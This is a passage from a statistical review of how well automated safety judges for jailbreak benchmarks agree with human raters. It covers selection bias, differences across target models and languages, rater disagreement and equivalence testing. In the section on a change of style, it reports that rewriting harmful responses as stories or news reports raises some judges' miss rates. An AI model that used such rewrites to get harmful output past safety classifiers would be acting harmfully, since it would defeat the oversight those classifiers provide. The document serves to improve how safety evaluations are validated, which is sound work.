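Combining judges did not help much. The average of several judges' scores had no clear correlation with the human ratings, and on some requests the judges nearly all agreed and were usually wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also reports that success rates for several attacks on Gemma 3 1B dropped sharply after the same correction for false alarms that reversed a ranking in the previous section.

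The researchers propose limiting benchmarks to the 41 requests that the judges handled best, which raises average accuracy to 70%. Some of that gain is luck, because they used the same labels to choose the requests and to measure the accuracy. A benchmark built this way would also leave out the kinds of harm that are hard to judge.

### The audit's selection of flagged responses

Another automated judge, StrongREJECT, scored the responses first, and people saw and labelled only those it flagged. This was reasonable because most attempts fail and one attack made up to 10,000 attempts per request, so people would otherwise have spent nearly all their time confirming refusals. But as with any partial verification, the labels can't give the four judges' sensitivity over all outputs, because nobody looked for harm that StrongREJECT had missed.

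The selection probably also makes the judges look worse than they are. One judge had already wrongly flagged every harmless response in the sample, and other judges may well make the same mistakes. The sample leaves out the easy refusals. Suppose StrongREJECT flags 100 of 1,000 responses, and a second judge correctly classifies 55% of those and 98% of the remaining 900. The second judge's accuracy is near chance on the flagged responses but 94% overall. The selection also lowers the AUC, because a cut-off on one judge's scores narrows the range of any related judge's scores.

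The audit's headline claim, that judges perform little better than a coin flip in adversarial testing, therefore holds only for flagged responses. The result is still serious because attack success rates are calculated by counting flagged responses.

The paper's description of its sample has either the counts or the percentages the wrong way round. It lists 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. According to the paper, the number of responses falls with each step from score 1 to score 5. If so, the top three scores, which count as harmful, can hold at most 60% of the responses, so the harmful share must be 22%. The paper calls this sample "relatively balanced", but nearly four in five of the flagged responses that people read were false alarms.

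The HarmBench classifier does much better on other samples. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested it on 596 responses from its own validation set. It caught 97% of the harmful responses, and 84% of the responses it flagged were harmful. An evaluator who read only that result would not expect an accuracy of 45% on another sample. The selection of flagged responses explains some of the gap. Different labelling rules may explain more, since the audit counted partial compliance with heavy caveats as harmful.

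### A change of style

The audit can't separate the effect of an attack from the effect of the selection. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, ran a cleaner experiment in which they changed only the style of the responses. They took 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses with existing human labels and had a language model rewrite each one as a bullet-point list, a formal news report and a story. A new round of human labels matched the originals for 99% to 100% of the rewritten responses. The judges' miss rates changed much more:

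| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

The HarmBench judge missed 6 of the 50 harmful responses in their original form and 18 when they read like stories, so its miss rate rose by 24 percentage points. Its accuracy fell only from 83% to 75%, because it also raised four fewer false alarms. WildGuard's accuracy fell by two points, but its misses rose from one to six.

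These numbers are small, but each response serves as its own control. In the least favourable case, the HarmBench judge newly missed 18 responses and newly caught all 6 that it had missed before. Chance alone would split 24 changes at least that unevenly about 2% of the time (sign test, p ≈ 0.02). If the judge newly missed 12 and newly caught none, the p-value is 0.0005. For WildGuard, the p-value is between 0.06 and 0.13, so its increase could be due to chance. The 24-point figure is the largest of 12 comparisons, so a repeat of the experiment would probably find a smaller one.

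The result fits Bin Safi's finding that two small judges detected none of the compliant responses written as fiction. Since several common jailbreaks ask for fiction, a judge with this weakness would make those attacks look less effective than they are.

### Agreement by target model

*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 10,389 jailbreaks, each spread over several turns of conversation. The paper compares two judges, Llama Guard and a GPT model, with human labels on responses from five target models. It reports only rates, but every rate fits a sample of 149 responses per model, so the counts in this table assume that sample size.

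| Target model | Harmful responses | Caught by Llama Guard | Kappa | Caught by GPT judge | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 134 | 109 (81%) | 0.15 | 5 (4%) | 0.01 |
| Qwen3 8B | 140 | 114 (81%) | 0.12 | 13 (9%) | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 108 | 98 (91%) | 0.83 | 28 (26%) | 0.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 104 | 79 (76%) | 0.53 | 93 (89%) | 0.74 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 138 | 107 (78%) | 0.34 | 127 (92%) | 0.54 |

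The GPT judge works well on two of the five target models and is nearly useless on two others. It caught 43% of the harmful responses across all five, but that figure isn't representative of any one model. The form of the responses may be one cause. Song and colleagues observed that the DeepSeek model sometimes switches language mid-response or mixes disclaimers with harmful advice.

Llama Guard's kappa varies almost as widely, from 0.12 to 0.83, but its sensitivity to harmful responses varies much less, from 76% to 91%. A chi-squared test of sensitivity across the five models gives a p-value of about 0.05, so even that variation is barely distinguishable from chance. Kappa is lowest for the three models with 15 or fewer harmless responses. For GPT-4.1 mini it is 0.34, even though Llama Guard raised no false alarms, because 11 of the 149 responses were harmless. Song and colleagues conclude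 that Llama Guard marks many harmless answers as unsafe, but its two highest false alarm rates come from small samples, 9 of 15 harmless responses for the DeepSeek model and 5 of 9 for Qwen3. The 95% confidence interval for Qwen3's rate runs from 27% to 81%.

Agreement between judges can vary as much by harm category as by model. On the DeepSeek model's responses, agreement between another judge, Qwen3Guard, and the GPT judge was 91% for financial theft and 22% for unlicensed legal advice.

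### Differences between languages

Government AI safety institutes and partner bodies compared a judge's verdicts with people's in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two differed on 18.9% of verdicts in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French, 6.7% in Korean, and 5% or less in English, Cantonese, Malay and Kiswahili. The most common disagreement was over responses that opened with a warning but then gave harmful content. The judge often accepted these responses.

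A shortage of training text doesn't explain this order, since the judge did worse in Japanese and Mandarin than in Kiswahili. But the results are not directly comparable across languages. Jailbreaks produced the most disagreements in every non-English language where the institutes tested them, and the Cantonese test included none, so the low disagreement rate in Cantonese may reflect an easier mix of cases. Different institutes also annotated different languages, so an unusually strict group of raters would make the judge look worse in their language.

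Results for the same language can also conflict. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a study of chatbot answers in which agreement between judges and people was markedly lower for Bengali and Odia. But *IndicSafeEval* (2026) found a kappa of 0.84 for safe-or-unsafe verdicts in Bengali, the same as in Hindi. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), a study of misinformation, reports agreement above 85% in most languages but lower and more variable in Igbo. An evaluator can't rely on a general finding about judges in Bengali and has to test the judge and task at hand.

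Judge errors can also look like differences between languages. In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) gave ten models the same 500 prompts in 12 South Asian languages and used GPT-4o to sort the responses into four classes. Only 12.8% of prompts got the same label in every language, which they interpret as a failure of the models' safety training to carry over. On a sample of 3,000 responses, the judge's kappa with human labels was about 0.64, which corresponds to raw agreement of about 76% given how often each label occurred. If the human labels were right and the judge's errors were independent across languages, a model that behaved identically in all 12 would get 12 correct labels only about 4% of the time (0.76¹²). This calculation overstates the problem, because some prompts are easy in every language and real errors are therefore not independent, but the 12.8% still can't be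 read as a measure of the models alone.

A panel of judges offers limited protection. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges disagreed substantially with each other across languages, even though each was fairly consistent with itself.

### A counterexample from translation

Judges don't necessarily agree less with human raters in languages with little training text. In *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), models translated English sentences into another language and back, and three judges scored from 1 to 5 how much of the meaning survived. Three professional linguists scored 300 of these round-trip translations.

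| Languages | *r* | Bias (judge minus human) | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource | 0.80 | −0.29 | 0.65 |
| Mid-resource | 0.77 | −0.35 | 0.76 |
| Low-resource | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.64 |

Burkert and colleagues conclude that agreement is no weaker for low-resource languages, and both the correlations and the errors support this. They explain that this is because the judges only compare two English sentences and never read the other language. The result is therefore little evidence of how well a judge would agree with human raters if it had to read a harmful answer in Tigrinya. It does suggest that evaluators could avoid this problem by translating responses into English before judging them, though they would then have to validate the translation too.

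The three correlations are almost the same, but the biases are not. The average errors imply that the differences between judge and human ratings have a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, so the 0.29-point gap in bias between high- and low-resource languages has a 95% interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.51.

Even this gap may come from the sampling rather than a real difference in bias. Burkert and colleagues chose equal numbers of round trips from four bands of judge scores. Translations into high-resource languages are mostly good, so a low judge score there is more likely to be a mistake, and linguists will tend to score the same item higher. In low-resource languages, high judge scores are more likely to be mistakes. Sampling this way would make the judges look harsher on high-resource languages even if they had no bias. Reweighting each band to its natural frequency would remove the distortion.

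### How to analyse groups

Evaluators should list the groups they will test before they see the data. The audit's four models and five attacks make 20 combinations, and even if a judge were equally good on all of them, separate tests at the 5% level would find at least one "significant" failure 64% of the time. A sensible starting list is every group for which the benchmark will publish a separate figure. For example, a paper that reports violation rates by language should also report the judge's error rates by language.

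For each group, the evaluator then reports the judge's bias, or its sensitivity and specificity, with a confidence interval. If the group has few harmful outputs, the interval for sensitivity will be wide. For example, if a judge catches 18 of 20 harmful outputs, the interval runs from 70% to 97%.

A significant bias in one group and a non-significant one in another do not establish a difference between the groups, because the second group may just be smaller. The evaluator has to test the difference itself. For scores, this means comparing the average of judge minus human between groups. For yes-or-no verdicts, a logistic regression does the same job:

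log odds of a flag = a + bH + cG + dHG

Here *H* is 1 if people called the output harmful, and *G* is 1 if it belongs to the group in question. Among harmless outputs *H* is 0, so *c* measures how the group changes the false alarm rate. Among harmful outputs, *c* + *d* measures how the group changes the detection rate. An evaluator who tests only the interaction *d* can miss a judge that flags more of everything in one group, because that judge's *c* is large but its *d* can be zero. When the same prompt appears in several groups, the evaluator should resample whole prompts to compute confidence intervals.

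Groups also overlap. If one language's sample has more jailbreaks than another's, the two languages can be compared fairly only within each type of request. The audit found that an attack's effect on accuracy depended on the target model, so averages by attack and averages by model can both miss a combination of the two on which the judge does badly.

Some groups will be too small for a useful estimate. Partial pooling moves each group's estimate towards the overall average, and moves small groups furthest:

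pooled estimate = w × group average + (1 − w) × overall average

w = τ² / (τ² + s²/n)

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the differences within a group, *n* is the number of outputs in it, and τ is the standard deviation of the true biases across groups. Suppose the overall bias is 0.2 points, *s* is 1.5 and τ is 0.5. A group of 10 outputs with an average bias of 1.5 gets a *w* of 0.53 and an estimate of 0.9. With 100 outputs, *w* is 0.92 and the estimate is 1.4.

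Partial pooling reduces the average error across groups, but it pulls the estimate for a small group towards the others, so it can hide the kind of failure a safety evaluator is looking for. The spread between groups, τ, is also hard to estimate from only a handful of groups. A report should give the unpooled figures beside the pooled ones, and a group that looks bad on ten outputs needs more labels.

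### When a validation expires

A validation tests one judge on outputs from particular models under particular attacks. The HarmBench classifier's results on its own validation set did not hold on the audit's sample, and new target models can respond in new styles. The audit tested no models with special defences, and its researchers warn that some defences produce garbled text that may be even harder to judge.

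Validation also stops applying when the judge's version changes, and sometimes nobody notices the change. In MultiBreak's human-labelled sample, the GPT judge flagged 3% of the DeepSeek model's responses and 9% of Qwen3's, but on the full benchmark it flagged 27% and 48%. For each model, Llama Guard's rates on the sample and the full benchmark differ by only a few points, so the sample does not seem unusual. The paper names the judge as GPT-4o mini in the main experiments and GPT-4.1 mini in the table of human comparisons. If both names are correct, the judge that produced the headline results is not the one that was compared with human labels.

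Burkert and colleagues set out a procedure for replacing a judge. They adopt a successor only after checking it against the remaining judges and the human scores. They keep every output so that the new panel can rescore the old ones, or at least enough of them to measure the offset between panels. They label each result with the version of the panel that produced it and never mix scores from two panels in one comparison.

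That procedure needs no new human labels, because the new judge can score outputs that people have already rated. A new target model or attack does need them, because nobody has rated its outputs. A spot check can still catch a large drop in sensitivity. Suppose a judge's sensitivity was 90% in the original validation, and people find 30 harmful outputs from the new model. If its sensitivity is unchanged, the judge has only a 3% chance of missing seven or more of them. If its sensitivity has dropped to 60%, that chance is 98%. Finding 30 harmful outputs takes about 60 labels in an attack test where half the responses are harmful, but about 600 on a benchmark where 5% are.

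## What counts as good agreement when human raters disagree with each other?

People who rate the same output often give it different scores. Some of the differences come from random error or carelessness, but raters also hold different views, and some rubrics allow more than one answer. An evaluator has to know why raters disagree before deciding how closely a judge should match them.

### How noise in human ratings limits correlation

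Random error in either set of scores lowers the correlation between them. Statisticians call this attenuation:

observed r = true r × √(R_J × R_H)

R_J and R_H are the reliabilities of the judge's scores and the human scores, meaning the share of each set's variance that isn't random error. The true *r* is the correlation the scores would have without that error. A judge that repeats its scores exactly has an R_J of 1 even if the scores are wrong, because a repeated mistake counts as part of the judge's true score in the formula. Even a perfect judge, with R_J and the true *r* both equal to 1, can't be expected to have a correlation with the human scores above √R_H.

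In *BenGER*, a benchmark of German legal reasoning (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), three reviewers graded each of 45 exam solutions without knowing who or what had written them. On a 100-point scale, the highest and lowest of the three grades were 23.9 points apart on average. The averaged grades had a reliability of 0.84, so the ceiling on a judge's correlation with them is √0.84, or 0.92. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, had a correlation of 0.76 with the averaged grades, or 0.83 after dividing by the ceiling.

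The Spearman–Brown formula converts the reliability of an average of *k* reviews into that of a single review:

R₁ = R_k / [k − (k − 1)R_k] = 0.84 / (3 − 2 × 0.84) = 0.64

The expected correlations follow from the two reliabilities:

| Scores compared | Expected correlation |
|---|---|
| One reviewer with another | 0.64 |
| One reviewer with the average of three others | 0.73 |
| Perfect judge with one reviewer | 0.80 |
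| Perfect judge with the average of three reviewers | 0.92 |

The fair comparison for the judge's 0.76 is 0.73, the figure for an extra human reviewer. Comparing it with 0.64 would overstate how well the judge does relative to humans, because an average of three grades is easier to match than a single grade.

The ceiling covers only random error. If all the reviewers make the same mistake, the formula counts it as reliable.

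### Matching people without making the same errors

*Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) used DICES, a Google dataset in which more than 100 people rated the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. GPT-4's ratings correlated at 0.59 with the average human rating, compared with 0.51 for the median human rater, so GPT-4 seems to match the average better than a typical person does.

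The average of over 100 ratings contains very little noise, so a judge's correlation with it could be close to 1. Noisy human ratings therefore can't explain why GPT-4 reached only 0.59. If the raters' errors are unrelated, averaging just two typical raters would give a correlation of about 0.64, and averaging ten would give 0.88. Averaging ten runs of GPT-4 would probably help much less, because most of a judge's error on an output recurs on every run.

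A judge can agree with human raters as often as they agree with each other and still underestimate the violation rate. Suppose 200 of 1,000 outputs are harmful. Each rater misses 25 of them and raises 25 false alarms, all at random, while the judge misses 50 and raises no false alarms. Two raters agree with each other on 91% of outputs, and the judge also agrees with each rater on 91%. But each rater flags 200 outputs, which gives the correct violation rate of 20%, while the judge flags 150, which gives 15%. A majority vote of three raters would miss only about nine harmful outputs, but running a perfectly repeatable judge three times wouldn't help, because it would miss the same 50 each time.

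Comparing the distributions of rating differences is more informative than comparing two agreement figures. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* plots one histogram of the differences between two people's ratings of the same question, and another of the differences between each person's rating and the judge's. The histograms look similar, and the paper concludes that the judge behaves like an average human rater.

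The width of the histograms also gives the size of the judge's own errors. If human errors have a variance of σ_H², the judge's have σ_J², and the errors are unrelated:

variance of human minus human = 2σ_H²

variance of judge minus human = σ_H² + σ_J²

If the judge made no errors, its histogram would have half the variance of the human one. Equally wide histograms mean the judge errs about as much as one person does. In this study, ratings of the same question had an average standard deviation of 0.8 on a five-point scale, so the judge's errors are probably about that large.

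A histogram of all the differences can also hide biases that cancel out. If each pair of human raters is counted in both directions, the human–human histogram is always centred on zero, so only the judge's histogram can reveal a bias. On average, models in *StereoTales* (2026) rated the harm of stereotypes only 0.11 points lower than people did. But they rated stereotypes about gender 0.12 points higher than people did, while underrating harm linked to income, education and employment.

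### Careless raters and honest disagreement

In the bias study, 26 of the 75 participants failed an attention check, which asked them to rate the difference between two identical summaries. The researchers excluded them, along with two people who gave nearly constant scores.

Including careless raters can make a poor judge look as good as people. If careful raters agree with each other on 90% of yes-or-no verdicts, but 26 of 75 raters answer at random, the average agreement between two raters falls to 67%. A judge that agrees with careful raters only 75% of the time would agree with this mixed group 66% of the time, almost the same as the human average.

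Evaluators can identify careless raters by how they work. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports removing 19 of 123 raters for reasons such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Asking raters to label some outputs twice also helps, because random clicks should be less likely to recur than sincere opinions. Removing raters for disagreeing with the majority is a mistake, since it also removes consistent minority views. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet fully separate sincere disagreement from rater error and poor task design.

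### Raters' backgrounds and majority labels

Aroyo and colleagues recruited US raters from several ethnic and age groups to study differences in their ratings. Google's trust and safety experts labelled the same 350 conversations, and their label differed from the raters' majority vote on 34% of them. The experts called 30% of the conversations unsafe when the majority called them safe, and the reverse happened for 4%. The violation rate is therefore 26 percentage points higher by the expert labels, and a judge that matched the experts perfectly would agree with the majority only 66% of the time. *All that Agrees Is Not Gold*, which compares the two sets of labels, argues against simply treating the expert label as the truth.

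Ratings also differ between groups of ordinary people. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) found that men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did, and that participants aged 51 to 60 found them 40.6% less helpful than younger participants did. (These figures come from an ordinal regression, which normally estimates the odds of a higher rating, so they shouldn't be read as percentages of the scale.)

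A majority label removes differences between groups of raters from the data. Suppose 60% of raters belong to group A and 40% to group B. Both groups call 10 of 100 outputs unsafe, and only group B calls another 20 unsafe. The majority label always matches group A's, so a judge that reproduces it agrees perfectly with the human reference but catches only 10 of the 30 outputs that group B considers unsafe.

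Automated judges match some groups of raters better than others. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) found that instruction-tuned judges with no assigned profile matched White annotators more closely than Black or Asian annotators, and college-educated annotators more closely than less educated ones. They matched men and women equally well. Finding these differences required comparing each judge with the full distribution of labels in each group.

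Majority labels remain common. *MME-Safety* (2026) compared GPT-4o's judgments with the majority votes of 35 annotators, found 92% to 94% agreement, and concluded that GPT-4o was comparable to human experts. Supporting that conclusion also requires knowing how often a single expert agrees with the majority of the others. For the 0–10 harmfulness score, the study compared rankings instead of scores to reduce the effect of "absolute-scoring bias", but comparing rankings can't show whether GPT-4o's scores are consistently too high or too low.

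### One judge, two clinicians

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* shows how much a judge's measured bias can depend on one rater. The study used medical conversations with the second half of the user's last message deleted. An appropriate answer had to acknowledge the missing information, ask about it or express suitable uncertainty. Two independent clinicians and the study's author, a physician, assessed 50 answers without seeing the judges' verdicts. The author called 54% appropriate, one clinician 52% and the other 70%.

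| Judge | Answers called appropriate | Difference from stricter clinician | Difference from more lenient clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | +32 points | +14 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% | +28 points | +10 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | +20 points | +2 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | +14 points | −4 points |

All four judges were significantly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was significantly more lenient than the other (95% interval 4 to 26 points). If the study had recruited only the more lenient clinician, Grok would have looked slightly strict.

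The two clinicians agreed on 37 of the 50 answers. Their totals imply that the lenient one accepted 11 of the other 13 and the stricter one accepted two, so most of their disagreement comes from different standards, which averaging can't remove. A majority vote doesn't solve this either, since the majority label mostly repeats the view of the author and the stricter clinician, who agreed on 47 answers.

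Agreement among the four automated judges did not guarantee that the clinicians would agree with them. All four judges accepted 31 of the answers, but the stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of those and the more lenient one rejected about a sixth.

### When a rubric allows more than one answer

A single rater can also consider two labels reasonable, for example if a rubric doesn't say whether a sarcastic insult counts as toxic. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy. Most validations force raters to choose one label anyway. Guerdan and colleagues propose asking for a response set instead, meaning every label the rater considers reasonable.

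Forced choices lose information that no later analysis can recover. Suppose that raters who consider both labels reasonable choose "unsafe" half the time:

| | Only "safe" is reasonable | Only "unsafe" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Choose "unsafe" when forced | Consider "unsafe" reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 50% | 20% | 30% | 35% | 50% |
| Output 2 | 65% | 35% | 0% | 35% | 35% |

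The forced choices are identical, but a platform that blocks anything half of raters could reasonably call unsafe should block only output 1. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices determine the response sets only if the task tells raters how to choose when several labels fit.

People and judges may also choose differently when both labels are reasonable. If a judge always picks "safe" in these cases and people sometimes pick "unsafe", their forced choices will differ even if their response sets (the labels each considers reasonable) are identical. Another judge could match people's forced choices despite having different response sets.

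Guerdan and colleagues tested eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. For each item, they prompted each model ten times for a forced choice and ten times for a response set. They then identified which judge an evaluator would select using each agreement statistic, and measured how well that judge matched people's decisions about which outputs to block and how accurately it estimated the share of outputs with a given property.

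Choosing a judge by forced-choice agreement often led to a worse judge. On the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of the eight judges by forced choices, and Mistral Small ranked seventh. Mistral Small ranked first by response sets, and Claude's blocking decisions were 30% less consistent with the human ones. On a task about the fluency of summaries, choosing the judge by a forced-choice statistic added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated rate of fluent summaries.

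The main weakness is that the human response sets are simulated. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers assumed a probability that a rater who picked the negative label would also have accepted the positive one, and varied it over the range they had measured in the judges. The experiment therefore shows that relying on forced choices can lead to selecting the wrong judge by a wide margin, but not how often this happens with real raters.

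The recommended fixes take little work compared with the possible error. The best is to write a rubric that settles such cases, or to add a "maybe" option with a clear instruction for when to use it. Where that isn't possible, evaluators should collect response sets and compare the share of people and of judge runs that accept each label. If they already have forced choices, they can collect both kinds of rating for about 100 items, which worked nearly as well in the experiments. If forced choices are all they have, comparing the full distributions of labels is better than comparing the majority labels.

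### Testing for equivalence

A t-test that finds no significant difference between judge and human scores doesn't show that they are equivalent, just as it wouldn't have for the two peak flow meters. An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first sets an acceptance margin Δ, then runs two one-sided tests (TOST), one against the possibility that the bias is −Δ or lower and one against the possibility that it is +Δ or higher:

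t₁ = (d̄ + Δ) / (s/√n)  t₂ = (d̄ − Δ) / (s/√n)

The judge passes at the 5% level only if t₁ is high enough and t₂ low enough to reject both possibilities. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the bias to lie entirely within the margin. With an average difference of 0.1 points, a standard deviation of 1.5 and a margin of 0.3, the results depend on the sample size as follows:

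| Outputs rated | 90% interval for the bias | Significantly different from zero? | Equivalent within 0.3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | −0.30 to +0.50 | No | No |
| 400 | −0.02 to +0.22 | No | Yes |
| 4,000 | +0.06 to +0.14 | Yes | Yes |

An ordinary significance test can approve a judge because the sample is too small to detect a real difference from the human raters, and reject one because the sample is large enough to detect a trivial difference. An equivalence test (TOST) on the average difference avoids this problem, but it doesn't show how closely the judge matches the raters on single outputs. The evaluator therefore also needs the limits of agreement, which estimate the range containing most of the individual differences.

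*Generative Responsible AI Data Evaluation Schema (GRAIDES) for AI Assurance* (Knights, Conlan and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge, GPT-4.1-nano, with two human raters on 118 conversations with a chatbot for the website of Westminster City Council in London. The judge was clearly harsher on conciseness, where its odds of giving a higher score were about a sixth of the human raters' odds, but its scores did not differ significantly from theirs on the other six criteria. For those six, the paper also reports Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The hypothesis of no difference predicted the data 3.8 to 14.1 times as well as the alternative. These Bayes factors are better evidence of agreement than non-significance alone, but they depend on which alternative the researcher specifies, and they don't show that the judge's bias is too small to matter.

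*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) applied TOST to agreement within a group. The study replaced one human annotator at a time with GPT-4o mini and measured the change in Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement among several raters. The equivalence margin came from the difference in alpha between two separate groups of people. The model passed on film ratings (p = 0.004) but failed on the truthfulness of political statements (p = 0.155).

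These results are hard to interpret because replacing one person in a group of 19 (film) or 43 (politics) barely changes the group's alpha. On the political statements, alpha was 0.098 for people alone, 0.100 with the model and 0.090 with random labels. Both changes are well within the average margin of 0.034. Random labels also failed the test, but their p-value of 0.092 was closer to passing than the model's. The formula also treats each random resample of the data as a new observation, so running more resamples can lower the p-values without any new ratings.

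### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask whether a judge represents a group of annotators as well as one of its own members does. Their test needs at least three annotators and about 50 to 100 randomly chosen items:

1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, calculate how closely that annotator's label matches the labels of the others, and do the same for the judge's label. For categories, the score is the share of the others who gave the same label. For numerical ratings, it is based on the distance from their ratings.
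2. Calculate the share of items on which the judge did at least as well as the annotator (ρ_judge) and the share on which the annotator did at least as well as the judge (ρ_human). Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether ρ_judge is significantly greater than ρ_human − ε. The allowance ε reflects the lower cost of using a judge.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for multiple tests.
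5. Calculate the winning rate, the share of annotators the judge beats. The judge passes if this is at least 0.5.

Suppose that out of 100 items, an annotator matches the other annotators better than the judge does on 16, the judge matches them better on 14, and the two tie on 70. Then ρ_human is 0.86 and ρ_judge is 0.84. With ε at 0.15, the test statistic is (0.02 − 0.15)/0.055, or −2.4, and the one-sided p-value is about 0.01 before correction. The judge counts as beating this annotator even though it did slightly worse, because a win means the judge is not worse by more than ε, much as in one half of a TOST.

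Calderon and colleagues tried six language models with four ways of prompting on ten datasets. On nine of the ten, at least one combination of model and prompt passed. A different combination may have passed on each dataset, so the result doesn't mean that any single model could replace annotators on all nine. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 did better than the open models, and adding examples to the prompt generally helped. Calderon and colleagues also suggest requiring a winning rate above 0.5 where the stakes are high.

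Nagl and colleagues applied the test to six judges of legal exam answers, with five blind reviewers and ε at 0.15. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 passed on solutions written by people, each with a winning rate of 0.60. Two other judges reached 0.40, one reviewer short of passing, and the last two reached 0.20 or less. GPT-5.4-mini also passed on these solutions when it was compared with only the expert who wrote the exam task, with ε at 0.20, but its winning rate against that expert was 0.00 on solutions written by language models.

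That failure matters because judges mostly grade the work of language models. But only 15 of the 45 solutions came from language models, and each reviewer graded an average of about nine of those, far below the recommended 50. With so few cases, even a good judge may not achieve statistically significant wins. The passes are no more certain, since the 95% interval for GPT-5.4-mini's winning rate ran from 0.15 to 0.95. Nagl and colleagues call the result promising but not established.

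### Why a judge can pass and still miss harm

The alternative annotator test counts how often a judge matches people but doesn't distinguish missed harm from false alarms, so a useless judge can pass when harm is rare. Suppose five of 100 outputs are harmful, the annotators label all 100 correctly, and the judge calls everything safe. Each annotator beats the judge on five items and ties on the other 95. The annotator's lead is 0.05, below an ε of 0.15, and the test statistic is −4.6. The test therefore counts the judge as beating every annotator, a winning rate of 1, although it found none of the harmful outputs. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified procedure for imbalanced labels, which a safety evaluator should use along with a separate check of sensitivity.

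Comparing a judge with a group of raters cannot reveal an error that they all make. Ordinary raters may not recognise that a technical answer is dangerous, or may believe that a useless one would work. A judge that rates such an answer correctly will agree with them less than one that repeats their mistake. If Google's experts were right about the 30% of conversations that only they called unsafe, a judge that copied the crowd would miss all of them and still look like an excellent replacement for a crowd rater. Evaluators can find such errors only by having people with the relevant expertise check some of the outputs on which the judge and the ordinary raters agree.

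## Which statistics should a safety benchmark report before a judge replaces human raters?

Medical journals have published checklists for method comparisons and diagnostic tests for more than 20 years, and in 2026 several papers proposed similar checklists for language-model judges. Together, these checklists cover most of what a safety benchmark should report, but a judge that misses most of the harm could still pass several of them if each were used alone.

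### What the medical checklists ask for

*Reporting Standards for a Bland–Altman Agreement Analysis* (Gerke, 2020) compares seven published lists of what to report. All seven include inspecting a plot of the data and giving confidence intervals for the limits of agreement. Six include setting acceptable limits in advance. The longest list, with 13 items, also includes the bias, the repeatability of the measurements, and whether the sample covers a wide enough range. Only one list mentions how to choose the sample size, and none covers how researchers selected their cases.

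The Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS) are a 15-item list from 2011. As reproduced by Oster, Carney and colleagues (2013) in *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology*, the list covers who the raters were, how researchers chose the raters and the cases, and whether raters worked independently. It also calls for "estimates of reliability and agreement" but doesn't name a statistic. *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies* defines reliability as the ability to tell cases apart and agreement as the degree to which scores are identical. A researcher could report an intraclass correlation with its interval and consider the item done. *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies* advises deciding whether a study is about reliability or agreement before collecting data.

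The reporting standard for yes-or-no tests is *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a 30-item update of a 2003 list. It requires researchers to report the two-by-two table, accuracy with confidence intervals, the severity of the positive cases, how they handled indeterminate results, and whether they fixed the threshold beforehand. It requires this much detail about the setting because sensitivity and specificity change with the patients tested. It doesn't require researchers to report how well the people who set the reference standard agree with each other, or how much error would be acceptable.

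*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) adds or modifies 18 items in the STARD checklist. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* covers the annotators' experience, the software version, and whether the data match the population the test is meant for. It asks for error analysis and fairness assessments only "if undertaken", so a team can follow it without checking whether the test performs worse for some subgroups.

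### What the checklists for language-model judges add

Rao and Callison-Burch recommend eleven practices, most of them about stating exactly what a coefficient measures. Researchers should name the type of judgment, publish the two-by-two table or at least precision and recall, report how often the judge declined to decide, and explain how they combined several criteria. Suppose a judge is right on 99% of 900 verdicts about whether a model refused and 60% of 100 verdicts about whether its answer was usable. Pooling the verdicts gives an accuracy of about 95%, while averaging the two criteria gives about 80%. Rao and Callison-Burch assume that the human labels are reliable, which they acknowledge is doubtful for subjective tasks, and none of their practices covers how to select the outputs.

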